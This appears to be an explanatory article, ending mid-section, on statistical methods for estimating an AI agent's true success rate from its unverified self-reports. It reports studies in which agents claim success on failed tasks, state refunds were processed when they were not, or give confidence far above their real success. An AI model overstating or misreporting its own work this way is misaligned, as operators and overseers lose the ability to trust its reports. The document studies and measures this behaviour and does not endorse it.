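# Can a deployed model's self-reported success rate be corrected without fresh labels?

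## What a model reports about its own success, and what deployment data leave out

When an AI model finishes a task, it often states that the job is done or gives a probability that its answer is correct, such as 85%. Its *self-reported success rate* is the share of tasks it claims to have completed, or the average of its stated probabilities. During testing, developers can compare these reports with what really happened, because somebody has written automatic checks or graded the results by hand. After release, nobody checks the results of most tasks. An operator who runs a coding agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) on 10,000 bug tickets gets 10,000 reports but hardly any verified outcomes to show how many bugs were fixed.

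Statisticians have methods for this kind of problem that combine the unchecked reports with older data with recorded outcomes. Each method needs an assumption about what has stayed the same since the older data were collected. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but whether the corrected figure can be trusted depends on that assumption.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives self-reported success rates without correcting them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Claude to assess a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses build on the model, with a fixed set of questions. Claude rated the task successful in 67% of the conversations and 49% of the API records. The rater was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also produced most of the conversations. For the website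 data, the team compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts in which users had given feedback; for the API, they used internal and synthetic data. Appel and colleagues say that neither set is fully representative, and they claim only "directional accuracy".

That may well be enough to conclude that Claude succeeds less often at software development (61%) than at personal life management (78%), but it does not establish how high either rate really is. The level matters because Anthropic (2026), in its summary of the work, used the success rates to lower an estimate of what AI could add to annual US productivity growth, from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using the website data and 1.0 using the API data. If Claude overestimates its own success, both of the lowered figures are still too high.

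### Success, claims and confidence

The *success rate*, the quantity to be estimated, is the true share of deployment tasks that the model got right. Papers also call it the base rate or, following medical usage, the prevalence. If 350 of 1,000 bug fixes work, the success rate is 35%, regardless of what the model reported.

A *success claim* is a yes-or-no report that a task is done correctly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer that a $686 refund has been processed when the database has no record of it. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps, claims need no interpretation because agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. Test code separately checks whether the apps ended up in the right state. Two probabilities describe how informative such claims are. The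 *true-claim rate* is the probability that the model claims success when it has succeeded, and the *false-claim rate* is the probability that it claims success when it has failed. In medical testing, these are called sensitivity and one minus specificity. A model whose claims are always correct has a true-claim rate of 100% and a false-claim rate of 0%.

A *confidence score* is the probability of success, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to an answer or a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such scores for coding tasks before, during and after the work, from a second agent built on the same model as the coding agent. Their opening illustration follows a patch that fails. The estimate starts at 72%, rises to 78% midway and reaches 92% when the patch is complete, and an agent told to look for bugs still gives 85%.

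An estimate of 85% allows for some failures, so only a group of tasks can refute it. Scores are *calibrated* when tasks given score s succeed at rate s, so that four in five tasks scored 0.8 succeed. Kaddour and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, whose scores after the work averaged 73% on tasks of which 35% succeeded. Those scores were not calibrated, because the average of calibrated scores equals the success rate.

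If a model's scores are calibrated, their average equals its success rate, but a matching average doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. Suppose a model gives 600 tasks a score of 0.9 and another 400 a score of 0.5, for an average of 0.74. If the scores are calibrated, the two groups contain 540 and 200 successes, so the success rate is also 74%. But the rate would be the same if the model succeeded on 80% of the high-scoring tasks and 65% of the others (480 plus 260 successes). An operator therefore can't work out from the overall rate how often tasks scored 0.9 succeed.

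Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, cautions that calibration is a property of scores on a particular population and tends to disappear when the population changes. Moreo also distinguishes calibration from skill. If a model gives 0.8 to every task in a set where 80% succeed, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish successes from failures. On a harder set where half the tasks succeed, the same constant score is also miscalibrated.

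### What the operator has, and what would settle the matter

*Source data* are earlier tasks whose reports and true outcomes are both on record, such as a test suite the developer ran before release. *Deployment data* are new tasks for which we can see only the inputs and the reports, such as last month's customer tickets. Machine-learning papers usually call these "target" data. *Fresh labels* are true outcomes that somebody has checked on deployment data, for example when an engineer reruns fifty of those tickets by hand.

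A quantity is *identifiable* when unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it to one value. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, the econometricians Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study the share of true positives behind language models' yes-or-no answers. They use the "identified set", which contains every value of the unknown share that fits both the observed answers and the assumptions. The share is identifiable if that set has a single member. Advani reports that two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld benchmark write "success" whenever they finish, regardless of the outcome. Their status fields would look the same at a success rate of 20% as at 90%, so the rate is not identifiable from those fields. Collecting more of them would not narrow the range of possible rates, as it would if the uncertainty came from sampling error.

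Deployment data contain no outcomes, so every correction must rely on some feature measured in the source data, such as an error rate or the share of successes at each confidence level. The correction's *anchoring assumption* is that this feature is the same in deployment.

### Label shift and covariate shift

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the task is impossible without any assumption about how the data change. Most of the literature relies on one of two assumptions. In what follows, X is the input, Y is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and R is the report. P denotes probabilities in the source data, and Q denotes probabilities in deployment.

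Under *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, the share of each outcome changes while reports behave as before within each outcome:

P(R | Y) = Q(R | Y), but P(Y) ≠ Q(Y).

Papers tend to state this assumption for the inputs, as P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). Lipton and colleagues prove that the property then carries over to the output of any fixed classifier, because the output depends on the class only through the input. The version for reports is weaker. The tasks may differ considerably in deployment, as long as the distribution of the model's reports stays the same among its successes and among its failures.

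Amos Storkey discusses the everyday example of email in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The share of spam rises, while the content of spam and of ordinary mail stays the same. Suppose the word "prize" occurs in 50% of spam and 5% of other messages. When spam makes up 20% of the mail, a message with that word has a 71% probability of being spam. When spam makes up 60%, the probability rises to 94%, even though the word is as common in each kind of message as before.

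Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of the outcome given the input stays the same:

P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X), but P(X) ≠ Q(X).

Storkey's example is the risk of lung cancer within five years, given a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for someone with given habits. A table of risk by smoking habits therefore remains valid, and only the number of people in each row changes. For a coding agent, the rows might be short and long tasks, with success rates of 90% and 40%. If the share of long tasks rises from 50% to 80%, the overall success rate drops from 65% to 50%, although the agent does as well as before on each kind.

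What an operator should do with an old score depends on whether they assume covariate shift or label shift. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, a cough would be equally strong evidence of pneumonia in both months, which is hard to believe in an epidemic. Under label shift, a cough is stronger evidence in January. The detector is still tuned to a time when the disease was rare, so it probably misses cases, and the true share may well exceed 5%.

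Lipton and colleagues take a rule of thumb from earlier work by Schölkopf and others that covariate shift suits problems where the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift suits problems where the class causes the observations, as a disease causes symptoms. A model's report on itself fits neither pattern neatly. The difficulty of a task helps cause success or failure, as in the smoking example, but a report written after the work also partly reflects how the work went, as a symptom reflects a disease.

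### Success as the class, and accuracy that follows from other classes

The literature uses the word "class" for two different things, and results proved for one do not automatically hold for the other.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers a case where the class is success itself. A language model judges whether responses are correct, and its sensitivity and specificity relate the share it marks correct to the unknown share that are actually correct. A deployed model's self-reports pose the same problem, with the model as the judge and its true success rate as the unknown class share.

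In other papers a model sorts items into outside categories, such as sick and well patients, and "success" means that it chose the right category. The unknown class share is then the share of sick patients, and the accuracy follows from it:

accuracy = (share sick × sensitivity) + (share well × specificity).

If a detector correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 70% of well ones, its accuracy rises from 72% when 10% of patients are sick to 82% when 60% are. This increase comes entirely from the larger share of sick patients, whom the detector classifies more accurately, and not from any improvement in the detector.

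The difference matters for the anchoring assumption. When 10% of patients are sick, one in eight of the detector's correct answers concerns a sick patient, and this rises to two in three when 60% are sick. If the detector tends to give sick patients higher confidence scores than well ones, the scores on its correct answers will rise as the share of sick patients grows, even though the scores within each group stay the same. Label shift then holds for illness but not for success, so a guarantee for a pneumonia detector cannot be applied to an agent's success claims just by replacing "illness" with "success".

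Moreo proves that the problems are closely connected. In his example, a pandemic changes the share of infected people behind a set of lung X-rays, and a hospital may want to estimate the new share, recalibrate its classifier's scores, and estimate the classifier's accuracy under the new conditions. A perfect method for any one of these tasks also solves the other two. For instance, a perfect estimator of class shares also gives calibrated scores, because one can apply it separately to each group of items with the same score and use the proportion of positives as the calibrated score. However, the proofs require a method that gives the right answer on any subset of the deployment data. Real methods achieve this, if at all, through an anchoring assumption that may hold for the full dataset but fail for some subsets.

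The methods come from several fields. Epidemiologists wanted to estimate the true share of sick people from an imperfect screening test, work that Tasche (2023) traces to Gart and Buck in 1966 "if not earlier". Credit analysts needed to adjust borrowers' default probabilities when the overall default rate changed. Researchers who count opinions or topics in large bodies of text developed *quantification*, the estimation of class shares in unlabelled data. Machine-learning researchers later rediscovered part of this work. Lipton and colleagues learned of the epidemiological version of their estimator only after submitting their paper.

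### The claims example

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a model on 1,000 tasks before release and checks every result. The model succeeds on 800 tasks and fails on 200. It reports success on 95% of the tasks it succeeded on and 40% of the tasks it failed. In deployment, it works on 10,000 tasks that nobody checks and reports success on 73% of them.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
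| Source data, success claimed | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| Source data, no success claimed | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Deployment data, success claimed | ? | ? | 7,300 |
| Deployment data, no success claimed | ? | ? | 2,700 |

Three percentages in the source data are easy to confuse. The success rate was 80%. The self-reported success rate was higher, at 84%, because the model made 80 unjustified claims of success and left only 40 successes unclaimed. The reports were correct 88% of the time, counting the 760 justified claims and the 120 failures for which the model made no claim.

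For deployment, the operator has the totals on the right and wants the sum of the "Succeeded" column. The model claimed success on 84% of tasks in testing but only 73% in deployment. It may be failing more often on the new tasks, or it may be doing equally good work and claiming success less readily.

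## Why the reports alone do not determine the success rate

Collecting more reports would not tell the operator why the share of success claims fell from 84% in testing to 73% in deployment. An average of a model's reports combines two things, how often the model succeeds and how far its reports exceed that rate, and unchecked reports reveal only the total. For confidence scores:

mean confidence = success rate + average overconfidence.

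This identity holds by definition, because average overconfidence is the average reported score minus the success rate. Kaddour and colleagues measure overconfidence this way. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro gave their finished patches an average score of 77%, but only 22% of the patches worked, an overconfidence of 55 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 61% and 27%, a gap of 34 points. The researchers could separate the success rate from the overconfidence because they had run the tests, but an operator who sees only the 77% cannot.

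An operator also cannot measure overconfidence once and subtract it from every later report, because it can change depending on when the agent is asked. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude agents for an estimate three quarters of the way through the work, the average was 17%, 10 points below the success rate. Subtracting the 34-point overestimate measured on finished patches would give a negative success rate.

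Looking at the individual scores instead of their average does not help either. Suppose a deployed model gives 6,000 tasks a score of 0.90 and 4,000 tasks a score of 0.65, for a mean of 0.80. All of the following are possible:

| Success rate of tasks scored 0.90 | Success rate of tasks scored 0.65 | Overall success rate | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 80% | 0 points |
| 60% | 35% | 50% | 30 points |
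| 30% | 5% | 20% | 60 points |

The operator would see the same 10,000 scores in each case. The overall success rate is a weighted average of the success rates at each score, and deployment data supply only the weights.

Success claims have a similar identity. The self-reported success rate equals the true rate, plus the share of tasks with an unjustified claim, minus the share of tasks that succeeded without a claim. In the source data of the claims example, this is 84% = 80% + 8% − 4%. In deployment, the operator knows the left side, 73%, but none of the three numbers on the right.

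### The mixture equation

A more general version of the same arithmetic covers any kind of report. Let θ be the success rate in deployment and p(r) the share of deployment tasks that receive report r. Let f1(r) be the share of *successful* tasks that receive this report, and f0(r) the share of *failed* tasks that do. Then

p(r) = (1 − θ) f0(r) + θ f1(r).

Statisticians call p a mixture of f0 and f1. For success claims, f1 is the true-claim rate and f0 is the false-claim rate, so the claims example gives 0.73 = (1 − θ) × false-claim rate + θ × true-claim rate. That is one equation with three unknowns, and it has many solutions:

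| Success rate | True-claim rate | False-claim rate | Share of tasks with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 20% | 97% | 67% | 73% |

In the first row, the model succeeds as often as it did in testing but claims success less often. In the other two rows, it fails far more often than in testing and claims success on a larger share of its failures, 50% and 67% compared with 40%.

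Without labels, a model's reports are consistent with every possible success rate, however many tasks they cover. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out which evaluations of a classifier are logically possible without an answer key. Ten tasks can fall into the four cells of a two-by-two table (claimed or not, succeeded or not) in 286 ways. If the model claimed success on four tasks and not on the other six, only 35 of these tables remain, because zero to four of the claims may be true and zero to six of the other tasks may have succeeded (5 × 7). Those 35 still include every number of successes from zero to ten. The same count for the 10,000 tasks in the claims example leaves almost 20 million tables, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

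Chen and colleagues prove the general result in a line or two. Let successes and failures have the same distribution of reports, so that f0 and f1 both equal p. Then

(1 − θ) p(r) + θ p(r) = p(r)

for every θ from 0 to 1. Unless some assumption rules out f0 = f1, the identified set is therefore the whole range. The proof does not depend on what r is. It could be a yes or no, a confidence score, the number of times a model says yes to ten rewordings of a question, or a list of answers from several models.

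The coding agents' reports were almost equally common among successes and failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that the scores of working and failing patches overlapped almost completely. They computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give 50%. For reviews of finished patches, the AUROC was 58% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty ranges for the GPT and Claude figures both include 50%.

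### Assuming that successes earn higher reports

Chen and colleagues consider several versions of the assumption that a model claims success more often when it has succeeded than when it has failed. All are plausible, but none narrows the range of possible success rates, because each allows successes and failures to have the same distribution of scores. The weakest version requires only that the average report be at least as high for successes as for failures. A stronger one, first-order stochastic dominance, requires that successes be at least as likely as failures to exceed any given score.

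Requiring the true-claim rate to be strictly higher than the false-claim rate barely changes this. For any success rate θ strictly between 0 and 1 and any tiny gap ε, the true-claim rate could be 0.73 + (1 − θ)ε and the false-claim rate 0.73 − θε. These rates differ by exactly ε, and the overall share of claims is still 73%. Only the endpoints, 0% and 100%, drop out in a sense, because the data then contain no successes or no failures to compare. A required gap of 20 percentage points would exclude nothing more, because both claim rates would still lie between 0% and 100% at every success rate in between. Only a required gap of more than 27 points rules out low success rates. If the gap must be at least 50 points, for example, the success rate must be at least 46%, but the operator would need another source for the size of the gap.

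Even reports that are clearly informative can leave the main questions open. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study the calibration of a model's scores when the only available labels come from annotators who make mistakes. Their counterexample for a single annotator translates easily into a deployment where an unreliable reviewer checks every task. The model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reviewer approves 62% of the tasks scored 0.9. Here are two explanations:

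- The reviewer approves 80% of successes and 20% of failures, and tasks scored 0.9 succeed 70% of the time.
- The reviewer approves 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and tasks scored 0.9 succeed 65% of the time.

Hanada and Futami choose the success rates at all other scores so that both explanations predict the same approvals at every score. The average gap between a score and the success rate at that score is 12.5 points under the first explanation and about 15.6 under the second. The overall success rate is 50% under both. So an operator who knew the overall rate and had a second opinion on every task still could not work out the success rate at a score of 0.9.

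### What a valid confidence interval would look like

The model claims success on 7,300 of 10,000 tasks, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 72.1% to 73.9%. This interval is valid for the share of tasks on which the model claims success, but it does not bound the share on which the model succeeds.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the assumptions allow for uninformative reports at every success rate, any procedure that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, must produce sets that cover on average at least 95% of the range from 0 to 1. If the procedure always gives an interval, that interval must be the entire range at least 90% of the time.

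If the reports are uninformative, the data look the same at a success rate of 10% as at 90%, so the procedure cannot adapt to the true rate. To be valid at every rate, its interval must include each value from 0 to 1 at least 95% of the time, so its average length is at least 0.95. The interval leaves out 0 at most 5% of the time and 1 at most 5% of the time, so at least 90% of the time it includes both, and therefore everything between them.

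The theorem applies to every distribution of reports, including one from a model whose scores are perfectly calibrated. The operator of such a model would be right to use its average score as an estimate of its success rate, but could not tell from the deployment data that the scores were calibrated.

### Adding the inputs and the source data

So far we have assumed that the operator has only the reports. In practice, the operator also has the inputs, such as the text of each bug ticket, and the source data with their recorded outcomes. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider the case where the operator knows exactly how inputs and outcomes are distributed in the source data, and how inputs are distributed in deployment. Their outcome Y is a category external to the classifier, such as sick or well, and they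 aim to find the classifier's accuracy.

Garg and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, without further assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if Q(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the input, is identifiable. Anyone who knows these probabilities can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two different versions of Q(Y | X) fit everything the operator knows. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that outputs "well" wherever sickness is more likely under the first version than under the second, and "sick" wherever it is less likely. On each of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under the first version. For example, if an X-ray has a 90% chance of pneumonia under the first version and 60% under the second, the output "well" has those same chances of being wrong. The two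 versions therefore imply different accuracies, and the operator cannot tell which is right.

This classifier is constructed to expose the disagreement, and for some others the differences cancel out. Suppose two kinds of X-ray are equally common, with pneumonia rates of 90% and 50% under one version and 50% and 90% under the other. A classifier that always answers "sick" is right 70% of the time under both. Similarly, an operator who wants only an agent's overall success rate needs the average probability of success over the deployment tasks, not the probability for each one. But without an assumption about the shift, that average is just as unconstrained, because the chance of success on each new kind of ticket could be anything from 0 to 1.

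Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Label shift and covariate shift are enough to show this. In a simplified version of the pneumonia problem, 20% of the patients in the source data are sick. 80% of the sick and 10% of the well have a cough, so a patient with a cough has a 67% chance of pneumonia and a patient without one has a 5% chance. In deployment, 45% of patients cough.

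| | Share of patients sick in deployment | Accuracy of "sick if coughing" | Accuracy of "always well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under label shift | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Under covariate shift | 33% | 82% | 67% |

Under label shift, sick and well patients each cough as often as before, so the rise in coughing must come from more patients being sick, and only a 50% share of sick patients would account for it. Under covariate shift, a patient with a cough still has a 67% chance of pneumonia, and the share of sick patients rises only to 33%. Any method receives the same data in both cases, so it can get at most one row of the table right.

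Garg and colleagues use bell-shaped distributions in their own example and state that the two assumptions give different error rates for *every* classifier. This claim is too strong because of a sign error in their derivation. The error rates are equal if the two classes are equally common in the source data and the classifier puts its cutoff halfway between them. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

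*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) examines a broader assumption than label shift or covariate shift, called factorizable joint shift. It requires that the change from source to deployment be the product of two factors, one that depends on the input and one that depends on the outcome. Label shift and covariate shift are the special cases in which one of the factors is constant. The broader assumption is harder to violate, but it no longer determines the class shares without further constraints. Tasche calls estimating class shares under unrestricted shift "an ill-posed problem" because many combinations of inputs and outcomes match the observed inputs perfectly.

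Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in a different task in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible answers, which must include the right one with a given probability for every class. They construct two deployment scenarios with identical inputs and source data. In the second, one class also occurs in a region of inputs where it is absent in the first. To be safe in the second scenario, a method without fresh labels has to list that class throughout most of the region, which makes its sets needlessly large in the first. Listing every class every time would meet the requirement but would be as uninformative as a confidence interval from 0 to 1. Neither unlimited deployment inputs nor randomizing the method helps. Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule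 out guarantees under label shift, covariate shift or another assumption that ties deployment to the source data.

Given such an assumption, unlabelled data can be very useful. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) illustrates this with points on a plane that a learner must classify using either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. The learner may assume that one of the two works both in the source data and in deployment. In the first case, the source data alone are enough to identify which. In the second, both coordinates work in the source data, but the deployment points lie close to the source points on only one of them, so the learner can choose that coordinate without deployment labels. In the third, the two coordinates look equally suitable but imply different labels, and the learner needs labelled deployment data to choose between them. The unlabelled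 points help in the second case because the learner has already assumed that one of the coordinates works in deployment.

### Three problems that stand or fall together

The operator cannot get around the problem by aiming for calibrated scores or a classifier's accuracy instead of the success rate, because Moreo proves that a perfect method for either would also reveal the class shares. Each proof starts from an *oracle*, an imaginary method that solves one of the three problems perfectly, and uses it to solve another.

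To see how class shares can be derived from accuracy, suppose a classifier labels 400 of 1,000 lung X-rays positive and 600 negative, and an oracle gives its exact accuracy on any set of images.

1. Ask the oracle about the 400 positive calls alone. If the accuracy is 90%, then 360 of these patients are infected.
2. Ask about the 600 negative calls alone. If the accuracy is 95%, then 5% of these patients, or 30, are infected after all.
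3. Add the two numbers. There are 390 infected patients, a share of 39%.

In general, with D⁺ and D⁻ for the sets that the classifier calls positive and negative,

share of positives = accuracy on D⁺ × |D⁺|/|D| + (1 − accuracy on D⁻) × |D⁻|/|D|,

where |D| is the number of items in the full set. No approximation is involved. Every infected patient is either a correct positive call or an incorrect negative one, and the formula counts both.

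The other proofs are similar. A perfect calibrator has zero average overconfidence, so the average calibrated score equals the share of positives. To get the accuracy, one calibrates the scores separately on the positive and the negative calls, then adds up the calibrated scores of the positive calls and one minus the calibrated scores of the negative calls. The step from class shares to calibrated scores handles each group of items with the same original score separately. Two groups may end up with the same new score, but the scores remain calibrated because merging groups with equal shares of positives leaves the share unchanged. Moreo obtains the remaining two reductions by chaining these.

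All of this depends on the oracle being able to give the accuracy for parts of the data. If it gave only the overall accuracy for the 1,000 X-rays, which is 93%, the operator would know that there were 70 errors but not how many were false alarms and how many were missed cases. The number of infected patients could then be anything from 330 (33%), if all the errors were false alarms, to 470 (47%), if all were missed cases.

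An estimator of class shares that was perfect on every subset would in effect diagnose every patient, because a subset may contain a single X-ray, and the share of positives in it is either 0 or 1. Real estimators are far less accurate. For estimates based only on reports, the reason follows from the mixture equation. Among tasks with the same confidence score, successes and failures have identical reports, so f0 = f1 within the group and any success rate fits the reports. To say that tasks scored 0.9 succeed 70% of the time, an operator needs a number from outside the group's reports.

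Such a number usually comes from the source data, and using it in deployment requires an anchoring assumption. Garg and colleagues make one in their method, average thresholded confidence, which carries over a cutoff on the scores, and they acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts. Other corrections carry over f0 and f1 and solve the mixture equation for θ, or carry over the success rate at each score and average those rates over the deployment scores. The choice can change the estimate substantially. In the cough example, solving the mixture equation gives 50% sick patients, while averaging the rates gives 33% from the same data.

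## Correcting yes-or-no success claims with error rates measured earlier

For success claims, the mixture equation has three unknowns. An operator who assumes that the true-claim rate and the false-claim rate are the same in deployment as in testing can take both from the source data and solve for the success rate. Epidemiologists call this solution the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen set out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

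### The Rogan-Gladen correction

With c for the share of deployment tasks with a success claim, and f1 and f0 for the true-claim and false-claim rates as before, the mixture equation reads

c = θ f1 + (1 − θ) f0 = f0 + θ (f1 − f0).

If every task failed, the model would still claim success on a share f0 of them. As the success rate rises from 0 to 1, the share of claims rises from f0 to f1. Subtracting f0 and dividing by the gap between the two rates gives

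θ = (c − f0) / (f1 − f0).

In the claims example, the model claimed success on 95% of its successes and 40% of its failures in testing, and on 73% of all tasks in deployment. The estimate is (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 60%, compared with a success rate of 80% in testing. The operator can now fill in the missing cells:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment data, success claimed | 5,700 | 1,600 | 7,300 |
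| Deployment data, no success claimed | 300 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

A claim of success is also less likely to be true in deployment (78%, or 5,700 of 7,300) than it was in testing (90%, or 760 of 840). This is because the model fails twice as often, even though it is no more likely to claim success when it fails. For the same reason, the share of successes among tasks where the model doesn't claim success falls from 25% to 11%.

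Subtracting a fixed number of points from the self-reported rate would not correct it reliably, because the error changes with the true success rate. With these error rates, the self-reported rate is 4 points too high when the true rate is 80%, 13 points too high when it is 60% and 31 points too high when it is 20%. At a true rate of about 89%, the unjustified claims and the unclaimed successes cancel out, and above that the self-reported rate is too low.

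### What has to stay the same

The correction assumes that both error rates are the same in deployment as in the source data, though the success rate may change by any amount. Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*, call this assumption transportability and explain why it can fail even when the model is unchanged. A fixed model treats a given input the same way everywhere, but its false-claim rate is an average over all the tasks it fails, so the rate can change if the mix of failed tasks is different in deployment.

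The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the claims. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that screens the conversations of commercial transaction agents for faults. The available sensitivity, about 20%, was measured per fault pattern, but the share flagged was measured per conversation turn, so the paper presents its correction factor of three to six as an order-of-magnitude illustration. Similarly, an operator can't use a false-claim rate for single steps of an agent's work to correct the agent's claims about whole tasks.

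A corrected success rate below 0% or above 100% can be a sign that the error rates are wrong. With the rates in the claims example, this happens whenever the share of claims is below 40% or above 95%. A share of 35% would give a success rate of −9%, and a share of 97% would give 104%. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, note that analysts usually truncate such results to 0% or 100%. Sampling error alone can produce these impossible results when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. But Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that they can also mean that the error rates don't apply to the new data. An operator who sees only the truncated figure will miss that warning.

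### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate inherits sampling error from three places: the deployment reports, the labelled failures and the labelled successes. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula adds these up. With n deployment reports, m0 labelled failures and m1 labelled successes,

variance of θ ≈ [ c(1 − c)/n + (1 − θ)² f0(1 − f0)/m0 + θ² f1(1 − f1)/m1 ] / (f1 − f0)².

For the claims example, the three terms in the square brackets are:

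| Source of error | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deployment reports | 0.000020 | 8% |
| 200 labelled failures | 0.000192 | 82% |
| 800 labelled successes | 0.000021 | 9% |

Dividing the sum by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points, or a 95% margin of ±5.4 points around the estimate of 60%. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the 200 failures, because they are few and a false-claim rate of 40% is harder to estimate precisely than a true-claim rate of 95%. Unlimited deployment reports would narrow the margin only to ±5.2 points, while another 600 labelled failures would narrow it to ±3.4.

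An operator who forgets that the error rates are estimates would keep only the first term and report a margin of ±1.6 points. Flor and colleagues tested such shortcuts on about a million simulated datasets, covering a thousand combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes. The traditional 95% intervals, most of which treat the error rates as known, contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian method worked as intended, as did an interval by Lang and Reiczigel, which slightly adjusts the counts before applying the variance formula. For the claims example, the Lang-Reiczigel interval runs from 54% to 65%, almost the same as the interval from the simple calculation.

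In medicine too, the labelled negatives can account for most of the uncertainty in a corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues correct the results of a rapid HIV test among 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The validation data cover 221 infected people but only 32 uninfected ones, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the original estimate, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%, mostly because the specificity is estimated from 32 people.

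The variance formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which is doubtful if a few customers submit most of the tickets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its team used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not, after measuring its error rates on 164 pairs. Because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, the team resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new error rates each time, repeated the correction, and took the interval from the spread of the results. An operator could resample customers in the same way.

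### When successes and failures draw similar claims

Every error in the numerator of the correction is divided by the gap between the two claim rates. With a gap of 55 points, a one-point error in the share of claims moves the estimate by 1.8 points, and with a gap of 5 points it moves it by 20. The next table keeps the sample sizes, the true-claim rate of 95% and the success rate of 60%, and lets the false-claim rate rise:

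| False-claim rate | Gap | Share of tasks with a claim | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55 points | 73% | ±5 points |
| 70% | 25 points | 85% | ±11 points |
| 85% | 10 points | 91% | ±22 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 93% | ±39 points |
| 95% | 0 points | 95% | undefined |

The larger margins are rough because the variance formula is an approximation that is inaccurate when the gap is not much larger than its own sampling error. In the last row, the model claims success on 95% of tasks whatever its success rate, so the correction becomes 0/0. In practice, sample estimates of two equal rates are rarely identical, so the operator gets a number, but it is one sampling error divided by another.

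A negative gap doesn't cause this problem. Rogan and Gladen held that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula works just as well for one that does worse than chance. If a model claimed success on 30% of its successes and 80% of its failures, its claims would still be informative, because the operator could treat a claim of success as evidence of failure and vice versa.

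A correction can also lack information because the judge flags nothing, as happened in the main batch of *Catching One in Five*. The paper concludes that no reweighting of an absent signal can recover the true rate of faults. This is right as long as nobody knows what share of the faults in that batch the judge would have caught. If it reliably flagged 20% of them, the absence of flags over thousands of turns would be good evidence that faults were rare.

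### More than two classes

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, wanted to know, for example, how many news articles each month are about terrorism, without caring which ones. The *adjusted count*, now usually called adjusted classify and count, is the Rogan-Gladen formula written in numbers of items:

positives = (items classified positive − f0 × all items) / (f1 − f0).

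Forman compared the adjusted count with simple counting on 21 text classification tasks. When 20% of the test items were positive, the simple count did not converge on 20% however many training examples the classifier had, because a classifier's false positives and false negatives cancel out only at one particular share of positives. The adjusted count did converge on 20%, but it was still far too low with only ten positive training examples.

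Lipton and colleagues extended the idea to any number of classes in their method, *black box shift estimation*, and analysed its errors. It needs only a classifier's outputs, so the classifier may be biased or badly calibrated. Suppose a model sorts support messages into billing, faults and other, and that labelled source data give the following *confusion matrix*, which records how often it sorts each true class into each category:

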